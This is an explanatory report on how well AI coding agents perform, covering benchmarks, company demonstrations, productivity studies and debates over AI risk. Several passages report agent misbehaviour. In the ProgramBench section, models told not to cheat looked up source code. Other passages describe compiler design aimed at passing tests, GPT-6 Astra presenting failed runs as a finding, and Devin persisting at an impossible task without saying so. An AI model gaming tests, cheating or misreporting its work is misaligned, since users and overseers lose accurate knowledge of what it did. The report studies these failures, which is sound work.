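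*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to send every warning through one new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is correct, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings will move. A test of the program's behaviour would miss this, but FrontierCode rejects the patch.

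Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. In October 2026 Cognition released a harder version, on which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra follows with 42.8%, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). A patch that breaks any essential requirement gets zero and the rest can lose marks for style, so these scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The share that meets every essential requirement is at least as high as the score. The results suggest that the best models of late 2026 still often write working code that a strict maintainer would send back. But the tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the results can't show whether METR's 24-point gap has narrowed.

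Acceptance rates in ordinary projects look better. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub and found that projects had merged 71.5% of them, but only 43% of those by GitHub's Copilot. Many projects are less strict than scikit-learn. Developers can also revise an agent's work before merging it, and some may barely look at it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites one finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review, and another that only 35.7% of the rejected ones show a clear failure by the agent. Merge rates can therefore overstate or understate the quality of agents' work.

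Checks on merged work support this. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make software run faster, and 18 delivered the improvement. In 17 of the 28 cases with new tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the patch had done anything. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 of agents' changes to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit ones.

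### Rules that nobody wrote down

An agent may break a project's rules because it doesn't know them. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected requirements from real code reviews. In one review, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, added a feature by changing a format that other people's programs relied on. The feature worked, but the reviewer asked for a version that left the format unchanged.

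He and colleagues built 303 repair tasks around such requirements, with one set of tests for the fault and another for the requirement. They ran each model with and without a written statement of the requirement. Only 54.6% of GPT-5.5's working patches met the requirement without the statement, compared with 70.5% with it.

Stating the rule removed about a third of the violations, so missing information was one cause, but GPT-5.5 still broke the requirement in 29.5% of its working patches after being told about it. He and colleagues used AI to plant the faults and adapt the requirements to new projects, and ran each model only once per task, so the exact shares are uncertain. They also kept only requirements that a program can test. Much of what a maintainer knows, such as which parts of the code are due for replacement, is harder to write down.

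### Time spent checking

Finding these faults takes time. Express Computer's *AI has outpaced how engineering organisations measure developer productivity* describes a survey of 700 engineers and managers by Harness, a company that sells software-delivery tools. In the survey, 81% said developers spent more time on code review since adopting AI, but 89% of the engineering leaders said productivity had improved.

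A survey by Atlassian, another maker of software for development teams, points to smaller benefits, though like the earlier survey it did not time developers' work. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The fall is surprising because the tools improved over that year. Developers may have spent more time on corrections, or they may have become used to AI and stopped counting the time it saves.

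### The bottleneck formula

Coding is only part of the job, which limits how much faster coding can help. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for machines with several processors, gives the limit:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of working time spent on coding, $s$ is how many times faster the coding becomes, and $S$ is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

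Suppose coding takes up 30% of the job.

- If AI makes coding three times as fast, the coding takes 10% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%. The total is 80%, so the job is 1.25 times as fast.
- If AI makes coding infinitely fast, the other 70% remains. The job is 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast.

The 30% is only an assumption. Published estimates of coding's share run from about 11% to 60%, which would put the limit between 1.12 and 2.5 times.

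If agents also take over other parts of the job, $p$ is larger and the limit rises. Hale (2026) reports in *Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner* that people have so far mostly used AI to write code faster.

Amdahl's law can't explain the slowdown trial, however, because $S$ can't fall below 1 if AI makes coding faster and adds no other work. The trial also timed individual coding tasks, so meetings and planning hardly counted. A developer becomes slower only when AI adds more work than it saves. If coding takes up 30% of the job and AI doubles its speed, the developer saves 15% of the original time. If prompting, checking and repairs then add 20% of the original time, the job takes 5% longer, even if the finished code passes every test.

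### What reaches the main version

If checking has become the bottleneck, companies should be starting many more changes than they finish. CircleCI (2026), whose service automatically builds and tests other companies' code, counted workflows, or automated runs of these checks, at more than 22,000 organisations. In September 2025 the average number of daily workflows was 59% higher than a year earlier, but the most active teams accounted for most of the rise. The top 5% of teams nearly doubled their activity, the median team's rose 4%, and the bottom quarter had no measurable increase.

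Most of the extra work was on branches that had not been merged yet. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored CircleCI's report, says the median team's activity rose 15% on these branches and fell 7% on the main version. Only 70.8% of runs on the main version succeeded, the lowest rate in five years, and recovering from a failure took 72 minutes on average.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that in August 2026 success rates had recovered and teams were repairing failures sooner. Since the first quarter, the number of workflows active on a typical day had risen 40% on branches and 17% on the main version. But the median main-version workflow ran about 1.7 times a day, the same as in the second quarter.

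The newsletter uses Little's law to explain why unfinished work causes delays. Under this law, the average time a change takes equals the number of changes in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes ten a week takes an average of two weeks per change. If agents let the team have 40 in progress but it still finishes ten a week, the average rises to four weeks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that many developers now work this way, using agents on several tasks at the same time.

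These numbers fit the idea that checking is the bottleneck, but they don't prove it. CircleCI did not compare similar teams with and without AI, and it sells a product for checking code. Counting workflows also doesn't measure how much useful software a team produces. An important feature and a trivial correction may each need a single run, and an agent that reruns the checks after every small edit raises the count without delivering more.

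In 2024, surveys by DORA, a Google research group that studies software delivery, found that teams that used more AI tended to deliver less. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that they tended to deliver more, but that their delivery was still less stable. RedMonk (2025), a software-industry analyst firm, also highlights this combination. The surveys show only correlations, since organisations that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways. Still, the change in delivery came at about the time that METR's estimates for individual developers, which use different measures, moved from a slowdown towards a speedup.

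## What can agents build on their own, and do the demonstrations hold up?

SWE-bench tasks involve changing an existing program. Researchers now also test whether an agent can write a whole program by itself, and AI companies have publicised several large programs that their agents wrote. Agents do best when they have an exact standard to check their work against. There is less evidence for projects in which somebody must first work out what the program should do.

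### Rebuilding programs without their source

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, is a benchmark based on 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools and interpreters. For each one, the agent has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program but not read its code. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source or download other people's libraries.

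The agent can check its work against the visible tests any number of times. Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, so an agent can't succeed by storing the visible answers in a table. Scoring takes place in a separate environment without the original program, because an agent could otherwise submit a few lines of code that forward every request to the original. A task counts as solved only if the submitted program passes every one of the task's hundreds or thousands of tests.

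In the first full results, from mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the researchers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar.

The result that drew the most attention was for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks, at a cost of about $5,000 to $43,000 at the median US developer's pay. That is a rough estimate, not a measured time. Opus 4.7 also did not strictly solve the task, because even the best rebuilds failed one of the 2,001 tests, for a rarely used command that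 edits dates.

Every model failed on every program in the largest group. One run on a very large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Failed attempts across the benchmark typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so the agents often produced most of a working program. In April, Epoch AI had reported that agents were still making progress when they reached their limits on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and that Claude Opus 4.6 might rebuild the programming language Pkl with a bigger budget (axisofordinary, 2026, *Links for 2026-04-12*). The later failures suggest that a bigger budget alone was not enough for the largest programs.

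Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Epoch AI warns that these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, so they can't show how much a newer model has improved on the 56%.

The original programs are open source, so the models had probably seen many of them in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering, and failed to rebuild some they did seem to remember. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes, though it may have helped.

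### Why a similar test found almost no successes

In May 2026, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) also asked nine models to rebuild existing programs, and no model fully rebuilt any of the 200. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Weeks later the same model solved more than half of MirrorCode.

Some of the programs are enormous, such as the video converter FFmpeg, but half have fewer than about 8,600 lines of code, so size can't be the whole explanation. The time limit doesn't explain much either. Yang and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps and six hours, but Opus 4.7 usually stopped long before it had to, after an average of 93 model calls per program and at an average cost of $3.81.

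The agents in ProgramBench never saw the tests. They had to think of inputs to try on the original program, and could easily miss unusual ones. In MirrorCode, an agent can run the visible tests and see that its work is unfinished. That feedback probably explains much of the difference in scores, although nobody has isolated its effect.

Yang and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on memory by making them write in a different language from the original. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse, which is consistent with their having partly reproduced code they had seen. But three OpenAI models did slightly better, and the others barely changed. In another experiment, the researchers gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. AI judges concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the source code. That percentage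 is rough because the judges often disagreed with one another.

Newer ProgramBench scores are much higher, but they may be the average share of tests passed rather than the share of programs rebuilt. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. Yang and colleagues count a program as solved only if it passes every test, because a program can pass most of its tests and still have a fundamental flaw.

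They also found that the models tended to put everything in one large file and write longer functions than human programmers do. The tests compare only what a program does, so code that would be hard to maintain doesn't lower a model's score.

### Devin's freelance job

Companies can demonstrate their agents on projects that no benchmark covers, but they choose which projects to show. In March 2024 Cognition presented Devin as the first AI software engineer and reported that it had resolved 13.86% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks. The previous best without help was 1.96%. Cognition also released a video in which Devin took on a paid job from Upwork, a website for freelancers. The client wanted instructions for running an image-recognition model on a rented Amazon server.

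On his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs, the programmer Carl Brown compared the video with the job posting and the project's code. He pointed out that Devin had not produced the instructions the client asked for, and that some of the errors it fixed were in files it had written itself. Brown did the job in about 36 minutes, while timestamps in the video suggested that Devin had worked for hours.

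Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI then tested Devin for a month and published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* in January 2025. Devin failed 14 of their 20 tasks and completed three, with three unclear results. They could not tell in advance which tasks Devin would complete. In one case, Devin spent more than a day attempting something the hosting service did not support, instead of reporting that it was impossible.

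Devin's SWE-bench score of 13.86% is more credible than the video, because other agents had scored higher by August 2024. But the score measured only small repairs, and neither it nor the video showed that Devin could do an engineer's job. In October 2026 Cognition itself wrote that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved", because models misread what users want, break unstated rules and fail to foresee the long-term effects of their changes.

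### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Cursor, whose code editor most developers in the slowdown trial had used, announced that its agents had built a web browser. According to Wilson Lin's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents worked for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Some planned the work, others wrote the code, and another judged at the end of each round whether to continue. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the part that draws web pages was built from scratch and that the browser "kind of" worked.

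A programmer who writes as embedding-shape downloaded the code and could not compile it into a program that runs. They also could not find a version that compiled cleanly among the previous 100 sets of changes. Cursor's announcement had included a screenshot but no working copy for readers to try. After Cursor repaired the code, the software developer Simon Willison compiled it and found that it displayed real websites recognisably, but with obvious glitches.

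Other critics disputed the phrase "from scratch" because the browser used existing components from Servo, an open-source browser engine, to read web pages' code. The Register quoted Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, who thought the agents' design was so bad that it could never support a real browser, though he did not think they had simply copied an existing one.

The agents did produce a crude browser, but its line count is a poor measure of its quality. Later that month, embedding-shape worked with a single agent for about three days and made a basic browser of about 20,000 lines. This shows that a simple browser needs only a small fraction of a million lines. It doesn't show that one agent is better than hundreds, because a person guided the single agent throughout.

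### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic's demonstration of February 2026 came with much better evidence. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can carry out. In two weeks, for about $20,000, the copies wrote 100,000 lines of code. The finished compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

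Carlini designed the conditions under which the agents wrote the compiler. When they tried to compile Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. To solve this, his test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the bug had to involve one of the files compiled with the agents' compiler. Each agent could therefore work on a different bug, using GCC as the standard of correct behaviour.

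He also reported the compiler's weaknesses. It needed GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its tools for assembling the final program were unreliable. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

Users soon reported that on some computers the agents' compiler could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, because it failed to find standard files. A comparison on harshanu.space found that it compiled the database SQLite correctly, but the resulting program took about two hours to run a test that GCC's version finished in about ten seconds. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, compared the work to that of a strong team of undergraduates. He also thought that some of the design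 was meant to pass tests rather than to handle C programs in general.

Anthropic's main claim survived these checks. The agents had written a compiler that could handle very large programs, although nobody would choose it over GCC. However, compilers are among the best-documented kinds of software, and the models' training data almost certainly included several. The Decoder's *Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes aim at Claude Opus* reports a smaller project, in which Xiaomi's model wrote a compiler for a Peking University course in 4.3 hours. Its first attempt passed 137 of the 233 hidden tests, and the final version passed all of them. Xiaomi says the assignment usually takes a student several weeks.

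Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a newer, more ambitious demonstration. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system. The company says it starts on a laptop and has windows, a login screen, file storage and an installer. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a check of the code, and what happened in the browser's first week is a good reason to wait for one before relying on these claims.

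### Why games were easy to rebuild

By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. Volunteer teams used to spend years doing this for a single game. On October 15, decomp.dev, a website for such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

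In the usual method, an agent writes code for one small part of the game, compiles it, and compares the resulting instructions with those in the original. The part is finished when the instructions match, and until then the differences show the agent where to look. This automatic check gives the agent an unusually clear target, and TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) also credits it for the agents' success. The job requires less design than a MirrorCode task because the agent can read the original's instructions and follow its structure.

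An agent rebuilding an existing program can also run the original to find out what the new one should do. Yang and colleagues compare this to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. But a real product manager may not have considered the question, may take a day to reply, or may give a different answer next month. The original program produces its output immediately and consistently, and an agent can run it thousands of times without taking up anybody's time.

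These checks are also useful in training, and *ProgramGym* (2026) turns rebuilding programs into a training environment for agents. Models that practise this task may improve at it faster than at other software work, which would make a rising MirrorCode score a weaker sign of general progress.

Some paid work does come with a reference of this kind. For example, a bank that moves an old payment system to a modern language can run both versions on the same transactions and compare the results, but a company that wants a new product has no earlier version to compare it with.

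### Work that people have to judge

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that can't be checked against an exact reference, including architecture, 3D design, video, data analysis and web apps. People compare the agent's work with the paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's is at least as good. The earlier results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Jones (2025), *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2.

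| Agent or model | Projects at professional standard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | Jones |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | about 21% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | about 21% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

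The best score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months. Some of that rise came from better scaffolds, which the Center for AI Safety used for its 2026 results, but it is still large enough to be strong evidence that agents can succeed at work a program can't grade.

It is weaker evidence about software engineering because many of the projects involve design and media. A single overall score would not show whether a model writes excellent web apps but fails at animation, or the reverse. The projects are also self-contained. The client has already decided what to ask for, and a professional has shown that the request can be met. Engineers often have to find out what several people want, then keep the program working as those requirements change.

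In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer Ethan Mollick describes a much looser request, in which he asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. Fable 5.2 studied the keyboard's software to learn how the lights and knob worked, and wrote six playable games on the first try. No public instructions seem to have existed, so it had to investigate. But almost any enjoyable game would have satisfied Mollick, and no existing users depended on the result. He still thinks AI falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

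### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the models' work by the standard it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October 2026.

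A score of 65% doesn't mean AI could save 65% of the staff's time, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgement. GPT-6 Astra, for example, successfully ran the code for a small experiment on other AI models but set their token budgets too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

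Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a second round that included newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. But the models tended to settle for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which matters for agents that decide for themselves when a job is finished.

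"None on any task" sounds harsher than it is, because Hong and colleagues had already removed a task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try. The task was making a basic chart, which Epoch now partly automates. If researchers drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining ones will always look out of reach. The test is also small, and most of its tasks are research and communication rather than software engineering. The results are good evidence that the best models still need supervision at a demanding employer, but they can't reliably show how much of an engineer's week the models could take over.

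### Which parts of an engineer's job are within reach

Agents can write a medium-sized program on their own when its behaviour is fully specified and they can test it as they go. Examples include translating old software, reproducing an existing tool and implementing a detailed standard. A company can use such a program if somebody checks what the tests leave out, such as speed and security.

Maintaining a program for years poses different problems from building one. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* describes a benchmark in which agents extend their own code through a series of checkpoints, 196 in all, so poor early decisions can cause trouble later. In one set-up, GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69.4% of the checkpoints but met the strictest standard at only 16.3%. Carlini's agents had similar trouble when their new features broke old ones. Maintainers also often reject working patches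 for reasons that tests don't cover.

None of these projects has required an agent to consult users who disagree and work out which program would be worth building. Epoch AI chose the programs in MirrorCode, Cursor chose a browser and Carlini chose a compiler. Clients still have to write the briefs for freelance work, though the freelance results suggest that agents are quickly getting better at interpreting them.

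## Why do some read coding progress as ordinary productivity?

Many people think progress in coding agents means cheaper software and little to fear, but they base that view on opposite beliefs about how good the agents are.

If a company can't trust an agent with its payroll system, sceptics see no reason to worry that the agent will escape human control. Accelerationists expect competing companies to keep improving the tools and everyone else to get richer. Better agents strengthen the accelerationists' case and weaken the sceptics'.

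The slowdown trial, in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower, therefore supports only the sceptics, because a tool that slows people down does not make them richer. Anyone who cites the trial to dismiss the dangers of AI while also promising an AI boom has to explain how the tools can be too weak to do harm yet strong enough to transform the economy.

### How the press used the slowdown trial

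Fortune ran a story on the trial in July 2025 and updated it in January 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, reported the main figures correctly but said the results contradicted promises such as a 15% boost to US GDP by 2035. A trial of 16 developers using early-2025 tools can't contradict a forecast for a whole economy ten years later.

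The story also said that the developers had an average of five years' experience, but that was their time on the project they were working on, and this familiarity is one of the likely causes of the slowdown. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, used the same figure when he told Fortune that experienced people who already work well may not need the tools. Another error, which favoured AI, was to call the tools "brand new" to the participants, when 44% had already used Cursor. Readers could easily conclude that practice would have removed the slowdown, but the trial found little sign of that.

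Rogelberg left out the wide margin of error and METR's view that AI might still help a lot on new projects. The January version added newer reports on companies' returns from AI but nothing about newer coding tools. A month later METR published estimates that leaned towards a speedup.

Joel Becker and Nate Rush, who ran the trial, did not encourage the broad reading. They told Fortune that the sample was small and specialised, and that later tools might well help developers. Rush's stated reason for wanting good measurements was that decisions about these systems are "potentially very high consequence", which has little to do with doubting AI.

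Sceptics have broader evidence than the trial. Humlum's study of 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces found that AI raised its users' productivity by about 3%, and the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI will make only 4.6% of tasks in the US economy more efficient. But Humlum's study dates from May 2025, before coding agents were common, and programmers' opinions changed quickly after that. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called agents "slop" in October 2025. Two months later Karpathy called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

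Safety advocates can answer the sceptics by pointing to this pace of change, since a measurement of early-2025 tools is weak evidence of how dangerous the tools of 2027 will be. The trial also timed people using AI, and an agent that wastes its user's time may still be able to do a great deal alone. Some safety advocates rely on weaker evidence, though. In March 2026, Liron Shapira claimed in *Liron’s 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC’s Datacenter Ban* that Anthropic's Claude Code had made him 700% faster. METR's developers got the same sort of personal estimate wrong by about 40 percentage points. Wiblin is more careful, and finds the evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first looks, because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. For the same reason, Marcus's complaint about unreliable models has held up better than the slowdown result.

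### David Sacks's argument

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House adviser on AI, set out the best-known argument for calm on Saturday, August 9, 2025, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The full text appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. Sacks began with a prediction that he attributed to "doomers", his word for people who expect catastrophe. They had expected the leading AI model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. He thought that three developments contradicted this:

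- The leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores.
- Companies kept leapfrogging one another, which he thought a rapid take-off would make impossible.
- Models were specialising, in coding or maths for example, instead of one model becoming all-knowing.

He concluded that the doomer narratives "were wrong", but added that the race was dynamic and "this could change". He most feared an alliance between the state and a single dominant company, which he thought competition made less likely. Five American companies were building leading models, and free open models offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. He also said that AI was "still at zero" in setting its own objectives and, in a phrase he borrowed from the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, that it worked "middle-to-middle" rather than end to end. People had to prompt it, check its output and repeat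 the process, so he considered predictions of mass job loss overhyped.

The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He was pleased with OpenAI's new GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian. Neither man's view depended on AI being disappointing. Sacks praised the "strong improvement" in quality and price, and the slowdown trial, published a month earlier, would have been awkward for him to cite.

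Sacks was right that no model was pulling far ahead of the others in August 2025. But many of the warnings were about AI that could do most of the work of AI research, which GPT-5 could not do. The absence of a take-off in 2025 is therefore only slight evidence against a later one.

The top models still score close together on many benchmarks, including the harder version of FrontierCode, where less than three points separate the top two. The gaps are larger on work that people judge, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra.

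**Leapfrogging** has continued too. GPT-5 had the longest time horizon on METR's chart when Sacks wrote, Anthropic's models passed it within months, and by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra was among the models that could finish week-long tasks. But leapfrogging shows how close the companies are to one another, while a take-off depends on how fast they advance. If one company is three months behind another and time horizons double every seven months, its best agent can handle tasks about three-quarters as long as the leader's. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the figure is a little over half. The companies could keep overtaking one another in either case, even as all of them sped up.

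Specialisation has the least support. The leading models remain general-purpose, and the freelance projects on which Fable 5.2 did well include architecture, 3D design and video as well as software. Models do have different strengths. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on one coding benchmark and lost to it on another.

People still need to direct AI, as Sacks said, because they choose what to build and check the results. But if Anthropic's account of its eight-day operating-system project is right, they need to prompt it much less often.

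Sacks's conclusion that there would be no runaway looks less secure than it did. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as before, and that using AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Doubling the rate of improvement is far from a runaway, and Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence shortly before selling shares to the public. Still, the estimates describe AI speeding up the development of better AI, which is the process Sacks thought the evidence contradicted.

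### Has Sacks changed his mind?

Sacks does not appear to have withdrawn the argument, but he now relies on it less. In January 2026 he called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States (Fortune, 2026). By September he told CBS News that public concern was "becoming a panic", but also that the risks "can be managed" and that making AI safe was up to the companies. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said of Anthropic's Dario Amodei in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In 2025 he had argued that the dangerous scenario was not happening, but by telling companies to stop if they can't control their systems, he treats loss of control as possible.

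Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article strongly on his side, quotes him saying that his "biggest worry" is a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as "a new species" that may reject human instructions. He attributes this danger to how a company trains its model, whereas the scenario he dismissed in 2025 depended on how fast a model improves. But his worry still assumes that a company might build a superintelligence.

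The government was more worried about stronger agents than Sacks was. Basu (2026) writes in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Anthropic's Mythos was the first serious challenge to the policy Sacks had helped design, which treated China as the main threat and catastrophic risk as a lesser one. In May 2026 the White House considered reviewing leading models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that a 90-day review would slow American companies, and President Trump weakened the plan.

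Safety advocates can reply that the competition Sacks welcomes is part of the problem. Having five rivals makes it harder for any one company to seize control, but also harder for it to slow down. When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for slower development, Sacks answered that China would "race ahead" if America paused. That may be true, but it means competition could keep companies building systems they themselves consider unsafe.

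Cowen has since challenged people who expect catastrophe in a different way, by asking why they don't bet on falling share prices. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (October 2026), Shapira says that a valuation based on his own pessimistic forecast still puts American shares at about 20 times the next year's expected profits, roughly their actual price. He concedes that Cowen has a better case on interest rates. Winnings from a bet on human extinction would also be hard to collect, so market prices are at most weak evidence about events that few investors expect to survive.

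### Optimists who expect AI to improve itself

Some optimists accept nearly everything that safety advocates say about AI's abilities. Prakash Narayanan, a former member of the e/acc movement who comments on AI news as @8teAPi, said in a November 2026 debate that he expected recursive self-improvement within a year and that AI might already be smarter than any individual human. Yet he put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" (Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*).

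His reason resembles Sacks's. He thinks no single system can take over, because AI has many players and somebody has to pay for every data centre. He calls the doomers' scenario a "perpetual motion machine". His view is also close to the trust in market competition that beff expressed in his founding text for e/acc.

Shapira, Prakash's opponent, thinks that nobody can justify a probability of exactly zero. They disagree partly about definitions. Prakash gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body for a silicon one, and he says that all biological creatures might die. Many safety advocates would call that doom. The economic argument also has a gap, because having to pay for data centres limits an AI that nobody wants to fund, but investors are eager to fund the most capable systems.

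In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that AI already helps to improve AI, but that improvements also get harder to find. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. His estimate is more useful than Prakash's zero because new data can prove it wrong.

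Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, takes a middle position. It supports laws to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors without practical human oversight. But it objects that fear of this outcome has spread to all use of AI in AI research, even though the field has used AI this way for years. The essay also grants that people who worry about self-improvement have so far been right about a great deal.

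### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University use "normal" to describe inventions as important as electricity and the internet. Their view does not depend on AI tools being weak or on competition being healthy. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics" and expects the changes to take decades rather than months or years.

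Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a new ability has little effect on society until organisations put it to use, which takes many steps. They say benefits and harms both arrive when people deploy AI, so governments and companies can shape the outcome at each step and need to worry less about how fast the technology improves. They also argue that many limits on an AI's power, such as laws, lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

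Unreliability is one reason for the delay. An agent that can do a job once may fail the next time, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. If an agent handles a bank transfer correctly 95 times in 100, the bank still has to check all 100. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a paper on this gap with Stephan Rabanser in February 2026, which they list in *The newsletter at a glance*.

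Software engineering is a demanding test of this view because agents are most capable there, programmers have adopted them quickly and few regulations restrict their use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the job has survived because people still decide what to build and answer for the result. In their account, once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it too, so engineers move on to decisions that AI can't yet make. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting.

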